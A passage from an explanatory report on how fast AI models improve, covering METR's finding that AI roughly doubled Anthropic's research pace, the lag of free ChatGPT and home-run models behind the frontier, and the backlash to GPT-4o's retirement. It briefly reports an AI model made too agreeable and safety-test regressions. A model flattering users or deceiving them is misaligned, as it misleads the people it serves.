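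On the other hand, METR doesn't seem to have set out to find a large speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's own documents also came close to METR's figure. In the public version of an August document, the company said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied 1.97.

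There is good reason to think that Anthropic sped up, but less reason to think it doubled its pace. The 80% attribution is an expert guess that nobody outside the company can check.

### Cotra's argument that the speed-up may compound

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a far larger change in how fast researchers work, and that this change could be self-reinforcing. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

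The argument starts from what makes a model better. Cotra treats capability as the product of two things, the computing power that goes into training and the efficiency of the software that uses it. Since the two multiply, their growth rates add:

pace of progress = growth of software efficiency + growth of training compute

Suppose software and compute each normally contribute 1 unit, for a total of 2. If the total doubles to 4 and compute still contributes 1, software has to contribute 3, three times as much as before. If software normally contributes 2 units and compute 1, software has to go from 2 to 5 to double the total, a factor of 2.5. Cotra settles on a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and how much of it is due to AI.

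Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter about equally, a simple economic model gives:

growth of software efficiency ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

If the computing power for experiments stays fixed, doubling the rate of software progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra then raises the estimate because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and arrives at a speed-up in research labour of perhaps 10 times. Cotra describes this as every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. The figure is close to the 12 times in the Slack polls, but METR puts little weight on those polls, so they are weak support.

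The gains compound because a better model helps researchers build the next one sooner, and that model speeds them up further. Under Cotra's assumptions, with software and compute normally contributing equally, a tenfold labour speed-up gives about 2.1 times the normal pace of progress, and a fortyfold speed-up gives about 3.7 times. Quadrupling the labour speed-up therefore less than doubles the pace. These figures don't account for new ideas getting harder to find, which would lower the pace further. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on whether each new model speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of the work slows it down.

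*AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) describes the same obstacles: researchers find the easiest ideas first, and all experiments share limited computing power. METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted most of the detail.

Under Anthropic's internal rules, the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with automation as a plausible cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), calls it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July were already past its early warning threshold.

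In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate that AI alone has sped up model development to 1.7 times its historical pace. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of reaching that pace by November. They now predict that AI will match human experts much sooner than they had thought, although they had not settled why their model was wrong.

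### Reasons for doubt, and the replies

When Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026 with an unusually large jump in its scores, some observers attributed the jump to an unusually large training run. Such a run gives a one-time gain, after which progress returns to its old pace. At the time, Anthropic's documentation for the model attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than AI. Anthropic also estimated that AI would have to speed up its staff about 40-fold to double overall progress. That is roughly ten times the fourfold gain staff then reported, and four times Cotra's figure. If Anthropic's estimate was right, even the 12-fold gain that staff reported in October would be far too small to explain a doubling.

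METR says it saw the compute data and could rule out faster growth in training runs as the cause. Mowshowitz adds that a one-time jump at Mythos was a reasonable explanation for the public models, but it doesn't fit once the unreleased ones are included. Including those models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. This is fairly persuasive, because the effect of a one-time jump on the trend should fade as newer models arrive, and so far it hasn't. It doesn't resolve the disagreement over 10 times or 40, which is about how much research depends on computing power for experiments.

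The acceleration may also be limited to tasks with clear answers. METR says that its finding covers "well-specified tasks" that a program or a language model can grade, and that progress on messier work may not have sped up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, makes the same point but still considers the central finding significant. Cotra's side can reply that building AI models involves a lot of work that a computer can check, so the loop could speed up even if AI stays poor at everything else. That reply holds for AI research, but a consumer who wants tactful advice about a difficult sister would gain little from a loop that improves mainly mathematics and code.

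Tuning to benchmarks could also explain some of the rise, and METR notes that Anthropic's models are running out of room to improve on its benchmarks. But tuning would produce an acceleration only if it had become much heavier since October 2025, because a constant amount raises all the scores without changing their slope. METR also relied on evidence other than benchmarks, but most of it is redacted, so readers have to trust METR's judgment of it.

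The fast pace of the reasoning-model era may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. Spending on a technique that starts with a tiny share of the budget can grow tenfold by taking a larger share, but after that it can grow only as fast as the budget. METR's data show no such slowdown at Anthropic up to October 2026, though the predicted period runs through 2027.

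### What could slow improvement by 2030

The dispute over acceleration matters less to consumers than it might seem. The table projects ECI scores from December 2026 at four possible rates of progress. The two fastest rates come from multiplying the recent public trend by METR's estimates, which gives only a rough guide to where such rates would lead.

| Points a year | Gain by December 2028 | Gain by December 2030 |
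|---|---|---|
| 6 (the non-reasoning pace) | 12 | 24 |
| 14 (the pace since September 2024) | 28 | 56 |
| 20 (1.4 times that) | 40 | 80 |
| 27 (1.9 times that) | 54 | 108 |

GPT-5 is 20 points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even if progress slowed to its pace before reasoning models, the best model at the end of 2030 would be more than 20 points ahead of today's best. Today's best models would stay close to the frontier for four years only if progress slowed much more sharply than that.

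Computing power is one place where that could start. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Epoch AI (October 2026) estimated that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At 2.5-fold a year, quarterly sales would be about 39 times as large in four years. In Cotra's simplest example, software contributes 3 units and compute 1, so if compute stopped growing, the pace would fall from twice the old rate to one and a half times. Software progress would then slow too, because there would be no new chips for experiments.

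Consumers might feel a chip shortage before researchers did, because companies use the same kinds of chips to train models and to answer users' questions. A company that runs short can tighten limits on free use or make a smaller model the default. Better models would still come out, but fewer people would get them at the price they pay now.

Much of the new capacity also depends on borrowed money. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, November 2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that this makes it easier for trouble in one area to spread. Revenue may fill some of the gap if lenders pull back. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* calculated that frontier companies'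 revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026.

A credit squeeze would affect data centers that are not yet built. Existing chips would keep running, and researchers could keep finding better methods for them. The bigger change for consumers would probably be in what they pay. A company that can no longer borrow cheaply has less reason to give away answers that cost it money, so free plans could get worse while the best models continued to improve.

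Companies or governments could also slow development deliberately. On September 12, while METR was working at Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", Chan and Huamani reported. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that after METR published, Lifland and colleagues and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called for a pause or a substantial slowdown. Anthropic's scores were still climbing quickly in October, so these calls had had little effect by then. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers to its competitors, which is why most of these proposals cover the whole industry.

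The effect on consumers would depend on what such an agreement restricted. A limit on training more capable models would still let companies make existing models cheaper and put them into more products. GPT-5.5 Instant scores 18 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, a gap equal to well over a year of progress at the frontier's recent pace, so people who use a model like Instant could see large improvements for some time even if nobody trained a model more capable than today's best. A limit on releasing models would affect them much sooner, because companies could keep improving models internally while the public kept the old ones.

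## The free ChatGPT model and models on home devices: how far they trail the best

Most people use whatever AI model a free product gives them. ChatGPT's free plan has usually offered a smaller or faster model than the best one OpenAI was selling at the time. The gap is easiest to express as a lag, meaning how long after a frontier model a free model, or one that runs on a home device, reaches the same level of ability. If the lag is a year, free users now have roughly what users of the best models had a year ago.

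### Nine default models in four years

The table lists the free plan's default models over time, based on OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) and *Model Release Notes* (2026). Each date marks the start of a rollout, which could take days or weeks to reach everyone. The last column shows how long each model was available in ChatGPT, including any period when only paying users could still select it.

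| Free default | From | Until | Time as default | Service life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 Nov 2022 | 13 May 2024 | 530 days | about 20 months |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 7 Aug 2025 | 451 days | 21 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 12 Nov 2025 | 97 days | 6 months |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 Nov 2025 | 11 Dec 2025 | 29 days | 4 months |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 11 Dec 2025 | 3 Mar 2026 | 82 days | 6 months |
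| GPT-5.3 Instant | 3 Mar 2026 | 5 May 2026 | 63 days | 5 months (as announced) |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 5 May 2026 | 6 Aug 2026 | 93 days | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 Aug 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 63 days | – |
| GPT-6 Luna | 8 Oct 2026 | still the default at the end of October | – | – |

GPT-3.5 was the free default for seventeen months, and paying subscribers could use GPT-4 for the last fourteen of those, starting in March 2023. Free users then got GPT-4o, but ChatGPT switched them to a weaker model after a limited number of messages. GPT-5 became the default for free and paying users in the same rollout.

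OpenAI now replaces free ChatGPT's default model sooner than it used to, but the change came in one step. The first two default models lasted about sixteen months on average. The next six lasted 71 days on average, with no downward trend among them. At that rate, free users will go through about ten more by December 2028 and twenty by December 2030.

Part of the drop comes from naming. OpenAI repeatedly updated GPT-4o under the same name, whereas today it might call some of those updates "GPT-4.1o" or similar. But the updates were small, at least at first. GPT-4o's score on Epoch AI's list rose from 128.8 to 129.4 between May and November 2024. OpenAI still updates models without renaming them, and it did so twice in GPT-5.5 Instant's three months.

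Paying users get more time with an old model. In June 2026 OpenAI said it generally keeps a model available for 90 days after releasing a successor. GPT-4o stayed available for six months after its replacement came out because some paying users missed its style. Free users don't get this grace period, so they can use a model only while it is the default.

Frontier models don't hold the lead for long either. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, and that the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Companies now replace their default free models about as often as a new model takes the lead.

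### What one answer costs

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer has to use the model's parameters, the numbers that training has adjusted. As a rule of thumb:

computation per answer ≈ 2 × parameters in use × tokens written

The tokens include any reasoning the model does before it answers. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its models, so this example uses two invented ones. The first has 200 billion parameters and reasons for 5,000 tokens before writing a 300-token answer. The second has 20 billion parameters and writes a 300-token answer without reasoning first. The first model does ten times as much work per token and generates nearly eighteen times as many tokens, so its answer takes about 177 times as much computation. A company can charge subscribers for that computation, but it is harder to give it away to the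 billion people who, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), use ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes three models, with Sol as the flagship, Terra as a cheaper option and Luna as the fastest and most cost-efficient. Free users got Luna and unlimited text chats, subject to rules against abuse. Before August 2026, they had a message limit, after which ChatGPT switched them to a "mini" model not listed in any menu. In February, OpenAI had also begun testing ads on the free plan and on Go, its low-cost subscription, so it can now earn money from free answers.

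Speed also matters, and the company and its users may both want faster responses. If the first hypothetical model writes 100 tokens a second, its user waits 50 seconds for the answer to begin. That much reasoning doesn't help someone who asks how long to boil an egg. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking, the reasoning version for harder questions, spent reasoning at its standard setting, because it had seen that users prefer faster responses (OpenAI). It reduced the time slightly again in February.

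### Which setting free users really had

Any estimate of the lag depends on how much reasoning free users get by default. GPT-5 launched as a system that could automatically pass hard questions to a reasoning model, though even then OpenAI identified ChatGPT's default model as GPT-5 Instant, the quick version. On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users, saying the purpose was "to maximize choice". Free users would then get GPT-5.2 Instant, and lose the automatic use of reasoning, unless they opened a menu and chose Thinking.

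In August 2026 a Think button replaced the menu option, and free users can now tap it to give Luna more time. Most people probably don't use it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August update, reports that the company runs its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, "like in instant", because that setting reflects the vast majority of usage.

Two models are called GPT-5.6 Luna. Epoch AI's score is for the July version, which went into Codex and ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's tools for programming and longer tasks. Free users got a separate August version, tuned for everyday chat.

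### Working out the lag

The lag is the time between the date of a free model and the date of the first model from any company with an ECI score at least as high.

GPT-5.5 Instant became ChatGPT's free default model on May 5, 2026. Epoch AI gives it a score of 143.6, with a 90% interval from 141.6 to 146.2. The first model in Epoch's data to score above 143.6 was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 144.6, dated March 31, 2025, so the lag was 13 months. The bottom of the interval would match o1, from December 2024, and the top would match o3, from April 2025, which gives a lag between 12.5 and 17 months.

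GPT-5.6 Luna looks far better. The July version scored 156.2, which GPT-5.3 Codex had already beaten by 0.01 points on February 5. Luna therefore trailed by five months, or six counting to August 6, when free users got their version. Given the margin of error in Luna's score, the five-month lag could be anywhere from two and a half to seven months.

The lag may have halved in a single update for someone who taps Think. For everyone else the comparison is unfair, because GPT-5.5 Instant is a quick model, while Luna's score almost certainly comes from a run with plenty of reasoning.

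Two pairs of models give a rough estimate of how much reasoning adds to a score. Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B in July 2025. The one that reasons scored 144.8, and the one that doesn't scored 139.0. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 139.7, and DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on, scored 133.1. The difference is about six points in each pair. Subtracting six points from Luna's score gives about 150, the level of GPT-5 in August 2025, so the lag is a year.

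The lag could be longer. The gap between GPT-5.5 Instant and plain GPT-5.5 is 15 points, and if Luna lost that much, it would score 141, below the model it replaced. OpenAI's other tests make that seem unlikely. On financial, medical and legal questions, OpenAI found that Luna's answers were about 62% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant's. Luna also did better on all four medical tests in the August system card. If Luna was at least as capable as GPT-5.5 Instant, the lag in August was at most 16 months.

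| Free model, as people got it | Score | Level first reached | Lag on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 128.8 | by GPT-4o itself | none |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May 2026) | 143.6 | March 2025 | 13 months |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with long reasoning (August 2026) | 156.2 | February 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-5.6 Luna on its quick setting (August 2026) | about 150, estimated | August 2025 | 12 months |

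The GPT-4o row shows that the free plan hasn't always trailed. In May 2024 GPT-4o had the highest score of any model, and free users could use it, within limits, from the start. Over the next two years the free default improved steadily but gained only about 15 points while the frontier gained 33, mainly because the large gains came from reasoning and the free default didn't do much of it.

These are lags on the day a model arrives, and they grow by a day for every day it remains the default. GPT-4o started level with the frontier and was nearly 14 months behind when GPT-5 replaced it, judging by the November 2024 version, the last that Epoch AI scored. A default model replaced after ten weeks adds only ten weeks to its initial lag. Frequent replacement has therefore helped free users as much as the quality of any one model.

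Epoch AI's list ends in August 2026, so it has no comparable figure for GPT-6 Luna. But OpenAI still divides its models by plan. Plus and Pro subscribers got GPT-6 Sol in the same release as Luna, and the Pro reasoning option uses GPT-6 Astra.

### Better models were often one tap away

Free users could get a much better model than the default by selecting it themselves. On January 31, 2025, OpenAI gave the free plan access to o3-mini, a reasoning model that scores 141.5 on the index. The first model to reach that level, o1, had come out 45 days earlier. The default was still GPT-4o, which scores twelve points lower. In March 2026 the free plan's Thinking option became GPT-5.4 mini, which scores 149.3, a level first reached seven months earlier. GPT-5.5 Instant, which became the default that May, scored six points lower than the Thinking option.

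In May 2025, free users who ran out of GPT-4o messages fell back to GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 135.8, about six points above the last GPT-4o version on Epoch AI's list. OpenAI's unscored updates to GPT-4o in early 2025 may have narrowed that gap. Even so, users may well have got better answers on maths or code after they hit the limit.

The 13-month lag therefore reflects both what OpenAI could afford to give away and what people bothered to select. The second can change quickly. If a company makes its free model reason by default, or makes reasoning feel instant, millions of people get a large improvement without anyone training a new model. GPT-6 goes some way towards this, since it can begin an answer while still thinking or searching. News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026) cites OpenAI's own measurement that GPT-6 Instant starts to answer questions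 needing a web search 44% sooner, on average, than its predecessor.

GPT-6 also changed how answers look. With a feature OpenAI calls Intelligent UI, ChatGPT can now put the stops of a road trip on a map or build a small calculator for splitting a bill inside the conversation. This doesn't raise the model's ECI score, but it may do more to make older assistants look dated than a ten-point increase would, because people can see it.

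### How fast a small model catches a large one

The free plan improves when a cheap model reaches the level of an expensive one. OpenAI sells small models under names such as mini, nano and Luna, and Epoch AI's scores show how long each large model stayed ahead of them. For each large model, the table lists the first small OpenAI model to score within a point of it or higher.

| Large model | Score | Small model | Score | Months later |
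|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | GPT-4o mini | 126.9 | 16 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 128.8 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 4 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 142.7 | o4-mini | 146.4 | 4 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150.0 | GPT-5.4 Mini | 149.3 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 156.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 156.2 | 4 |

The delay fell sharply when reasoning models appeared and has stayed between four and seven months since. But a small model that reasons for a long time isn't always cheap per answer, so the table makes the later models look somewhat better than they are.

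The price of a given level of AI ability is almost certainly falling too, and two OpenAI models allow a clean comparison. In July 2026, eleven weeks after GPT-5.5 came out, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Terra as competitive with it at half the cost. Epoch AI scores them almost equally, at 158.9 for Terra and 158.7 for GPT-5.5. If the price halved every eleven weeks, it would fall about 27-fold in a year. One company's prices over one summer are thin evidence for that rate, and a new model's price depends on competition and profit margins as well as computing costs.

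Falling prices don't guarantee better free answers, because OpenAI can use the savings to offer a more capable model, allow more messages or improve its own finances. In August 2026, free users got both a more capable model and more messages.

### Models that run at home

Instead of using the free plan, a person can download an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the parameters, and run it on a home computer. The same calculation works for these models. The number before the "B" in a model's name is its number of parameters in billions.

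| Model | Released | Score | Level first reached by | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 122.4 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 15 months |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 130.8 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 6 months |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 136.8 | o1, December 2024 | 8 months |
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 142.4 | o1, December 2024 | 15 months |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | April 2026 | 145.0 | o3, April 2025 | 12 months |

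The lag ranges from six to fifteen months with no obvious trend, and a small difference in scores can change it by months. For example, gpt-oss-20b has a lag of eight months because it scored a fraction of a point above o1-mini, but a tie would have made the lag eleven months. These scores therefore support only a rough estimate of about a year.

The free ChatGPT plan lags by roughly the same amount. In the spring of 2026, Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, a model anyone could download, scored slightly higher on a good home computer than the free plan's GPT-5.5 Instant, though their margins of error overlap. Qwen reached that score by reasoning at length, and people who run it at home also have to set up web search and other tools themselves.

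Google's Gemma models are also useful because their size hardly changed. The score rose 20 points in the 21 months from Gemma 2 27B to Gemma 4 31B, as much as from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. A computer that could run Gemma 2 27B in 2024 with a little memory to spare could have had the whole gain without new hardware, so it did not become obsolete even though each model on it did.

### Distillation: a small model learns from a large one

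Two techniques do much to make such models possible. One is distillation, in which a small model, the student, learns from a large one, the teacher. In ordinary training, a model learns to predict the next token of a text, and only one answer counts as right. A teacher instead provides probabilities for many possible tokens. Given "The capital of Australia is", it might put 90% on Canberra, 7% on Sydney, 2% on Melbourne and almost nothing on "banana". By learning to match these probabilities, the student learns which mistakes are reasonable as well as which answer is right.

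The training process measures the mismatch with a formula:

mismatch = Σ p × log(p / q)

Here *p* is the probability the teacher assigns to a token, *q* is the probability the student assigns to it, and the sum runs over every possible token. The mismatch is zero when *p* and *q* are equal for every token, and training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce it. In a simpler version, the teacher writes many answers, often with the reasoning behind them, and the student trains on that text instead of the probabilities.

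Distillation helps explain both why the lag exists and why it stays short. A teacher model has to exist before a student can learn from it, so the student normally arrives later. But copying the teacher's behavior takes much less computing power than developing it did. The student has fewer parameters in which to store facts, so it tends to lose obscure knowledge first, such as the bus routes of a small town, though it may still solve an equation as well as its teacher.

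### Quantization and the memory of a phone

Quantization makes a finished model smaller by storing each parameter less precisely, often as a 4-bit number instead of the 16-bit number developers commonly release. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so the software groups the parameters into small blocks and stores one scale for each block. If a block's scale is 0.1, a parameter of 0.234 is stored as 2 and read back as 2 × 0.1, or 0.2. These rounding errors are small and tend to cancel out, so a model usually loses only a little ability at four bits, but the loss grows quickly below that.

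With blocks of 32 parameters and a 16-bit scale for each block, the average is 4 + 16/32 = 4.5 bits per parameter. The memory that a model needs follows directly:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter / 8

| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4.5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 8 GB | 4 GB | 2.3 GB |
| 31 billion | 62 GB | 31 GB | 17.4 GB |
| 235 billion | 470 GB | 235 GB | 132 GB |

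On a phone with 8 GB of memory, the operating system and open apps might need half of it, so a 4-billion-parameter model fits only after quantization. A 31-billion-parameter model needs more than twice the phone's entire memory even at 4.5 bits per parameter, but it fits on a graphics card with 24 GB or a laptop with 32 GB. Anyone may download the largest open-weight models, but running one takes several such machines.

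The conversation takes up memory as well. A model stores intermediate results for every token so far to avoid recomputing them. A model with 32 layers that stores 2,048 numbers per layer, at two bytes each, needs about 131 kilobytes per token. A conversation of 8,000 tokens then takes another gigabyte, which is a small share of a laptop's memory but a significant share of a phone's. Long reasoning, the technique that has raised scores most, also uses this memory, so phones are badly placed to benefit from it.

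Memory also limits speed, because for every token the processor has to read the parameters in use. If a phone reads 60 GB a second, a 2.3 GB model can write at most 26 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. A 17.4 GB model could write about three, if it fit in memory.

Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B gets around the speed limit by using only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for any one token, which is what "A3B" refers to. It runs about as fast as a 3-billion-parameter model but still needs nearly 20 GB of memory, so the design helps on a laptop with plenty of memory but not on a phone.

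The lag for phones is harder to estimate. In April 2024 Microsoft released phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. Epoch AI scores it at 117.0 and the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo at 114.3. So a model small enough for a phone had caught up with the kind of model that free ChatGPT users still had, about 13 months after GPT-4 passed that level. But Epoch's list has no model from 2025 or 2026 labeled as this small, so the current lag is unknown. It is probably longer than the lag of about a year for home computers, because much of the recent progress depends on long reasoning.

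Of the four tests of obsolescence, phones are therefore most likely to fail incompatibility. A software update can replace a 4-billion-parameter model with a better one of the same size, but it can't add memory. If the assistant people want in 2029 needs 12 GB, people with 8 GB phones will have to use it through a data center or do without it.

### When the newer default was worse

Frequent replacement has improved the models in most respects, but GPT-6 Luna did worse than GPT-5.6 Luna on some of OpenAI's own safety tests. These results come from an AI-written summary of the system card on News Wire, a New Zealand site. On deliberately difficult prompts, GPT-6 Luna did worse on self-harm, gore and sexual content. On tests for users under 18, both GPT-6 Luna and the larger GPT-6 Sol got significantly worse on age-restricted content, sexual content and emotional reliance on the chatbot.

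Some of this undoes recent progress. The under-18 tests were new in August, when OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Luna gave an acceptable answer to 86% of the prompts about age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges, up from 73% for the last version of GPT-5.5 Instant. But in simulated conversations about self-harm with a user who keeps pushing, that update lowered the share of acceptable replies from 97% to 91% for Luna and 90% for Sol. OpenAI said it had not seen more bad replies when it tried the models on real users.

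OpenAI reviewed GPT-6's test failures by hand and judged most of them low severity. It also applies an extra filter for younger users, which the tests leave out, and it thinks the test of emotional reliance is too sensitive to the model calling someone "bro" or "bestie". The company warns that such tests concentrate on hard cases and don't measure how often problems occur in ordinary use. These points are reasonable, but they come from the company that chose to release the model, and parents can't check them. GPT-6 also improved on other safety measures. It deceives less and better resists attempts to trick it into breaking its rules.

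A model can also get worse without changing its name. When OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time in January 2026, it accidentally cut the Extended setting too, which paying users choose when they want the model to think longer. OpenAI fixed the mistake on February 4. In April 2025, it withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too agreeable. That June, it withdrew an update to o4-mini less than a week after releasing it because its monitoring had flagged more problem content.

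Users can lose features in the same way. In May 2026 an update to GPT-5.5 Instant removed canvas, a separate panel for editing documents and code, and OpenAI moved those functions into the chat. Paying users could keep canvas for a while by choosing an older model, but people on the free plan lost it the day of the update.

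## GPT-4o: the replaced model that users wanted back

OpenAI has replaced most of ChatGPT's default models with little complaint from users, but GPT-4o is the big exception. When OpenAI replaced it with a much higher-scoring model in August 2025, so many users objected that the company brought it back. Some were still campaigning for it in October 2026, eight months after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT for good.

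### Two removals and one return

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. On August 7, 2025, GPT-5 replaced it as ChatGPT's default, and GPT-4o disappeared from the menu for free users and most paying users.

The protest started within hours. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression and had a warmth that "felt... human". Altman replied on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o". NYU Stern's *Friend or Tool?* says OpenAI partially restored the model within 24 hours, but Platformer says Altman made the announcement on Sunday, three days after the launch. Only paying users got it back. ITPro's *OpenAI admits losing access to GPT-4o will feel frustrating for users* says Altman had also promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal.

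After OpenAI restored GPT-4o, users who selected it could still get replies from another model. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models midway through a conversation when it turned to sensitive or emotional topics. This affected people who wanted GPT-4o specifically for those conversations.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, only 15 days later. Business and education customers could keep using it until April 3 in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular job, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

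GPT-4o stayed available longer in the API, the service through which developers build OpenAI's models into their own software, than in ChatGPT. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people using the API to set up a replacement at home. But OpenAI removed the version that matched ChatGPT's from the API on February 17 and never released a snapshot (an unchanging copy) of it. The newest snapshot dates from November 2024, so anyone who rebuilt GPT-4o after that removal got an older model than the one they had lost. OpenAI will shut down the last two snapshots on January 14, 2027, and recommends GPT-6 Luna instead.

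### How many people still chose it

OpenAI (2026) justified the retirement partly by saying that "only 0.1% of users" still chose GPT-4o each day. The figure understates demand because it seems to count all ChatGPT users, most of whom were on the free plan, where GPT-4o had not been available since August.

The number of people in that 0.1% is also unclear. Sources' *OpenAI’s 4o Valentine’s breakup* applied it to 800 million weekly users and got 800,000 people. Quiroz-Gutierrez applied it to an estimated 100 million daily users and got 100,000. That daily estimate is slightly too low to fit the weekly total. Every weekly user opens ChatGPT on at least one day out of seven, so 800 million weekly users means an average of at least 114 million daily users.

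A better comparison is with the people who could choose GPT-4o. Two weeks after the model's retirement, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) reported over 900 million weekly users and over 50 million consumer subscribers.

| User total assumed | 0.1% of it | As a share of 50 million subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million a day | 100,000 | 0.2% |
| 114 million a day | 114,000 | 0.2% |
| 800 million a week | 800,000 | 1.6% |
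| 900 million a week | 900,000 | 1.8% |

The share would be higher if some subscribers, such as those on the cheaper Go plan, couldn't select GPT-4o, but it was probably still a few percent at most. Demand among free users, who were the large majority, is unknown. Small (2026) reported that a petition to save the model had over 21,000 signatures. Although that is a lot for a piece of software, it is a very small fraction of the product's 900 million users.

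### What the protesters wrote

Three studies sort the protesters' posts by complaint. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) and *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) use posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) uses posts found by searching for terms such as "4o" and compares Japanese posts with English ones.

| Study | Sample | Period | Who sorted the posts |
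|---|---|---|---|
| Lai | 1,482 posts from 381 accounts, in English | August 6–14, 2025 | Two researchers |
| Naito | 74 posts in Japanese and 76 in English | August 8–9, 2025 | The author and GPT-5 Thinking |
| Wu | 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts, in 38 languages | August 2025 to March 2026 | GPT-4o mini |

People who post under a hashtag meaning "keep 4o" mostly want to keep the model, so these samples can't show how common such feelings were among ChatGPT's users. They are more useful for distinguishing three complaints: people had lost a companion, a way of working, or the right to choose.

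Companionship came up most often. Lai found attachment to the model in 402 posts, which was 27% of the total but about two thirds of the 611 posts that had enough detail to fit any of Lai's categories. Some users had named the model and thought of it as one particular being, including one who wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

Naito found attachment in 58 of the 74 Japanese posts (78%) and 29 of the 76 English ones (38%). Naito attributes the difference to culture, arguing that Japanese users tend to see themselves through their relationships and so describe a loss, whereas English speakers turn more often to protest, irony and jokes. The gap is too large to be chance, but this explanation is a guess. The study didn't adjust for who was posting. It also put ambiguous posts in the more emotional category, which may have widened the gap because the human and AI coders disagreed about ambiguous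 emotional tone more often in Japanese.

In Lai's sample, 192 posts (13%) mentioned lost working habits, and 93 expressed both dependence on the model for work and attachment to it. One user had treated GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden removal "a huge blow". These users had spent months learning what to ask for and how to ask for it, and that knowledge didn't fully transfer to GPT-5. In Wu's larger sample, 63% of the posts that cited personal support or a history of working together also cited trust or a relationship, so the model's roles as colleague and companion often overlapped.

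The third complaint was about the decision itself. Of the posts in Wu's sample that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 29% cited users' rights or the legitimacy of the decision, and 37% cited trust and relationships (a post could have two reasons). Among posts that made a demand, 46% asked OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility, 42% asked for access to the model, and only 1% asked for compensation or similar redress.

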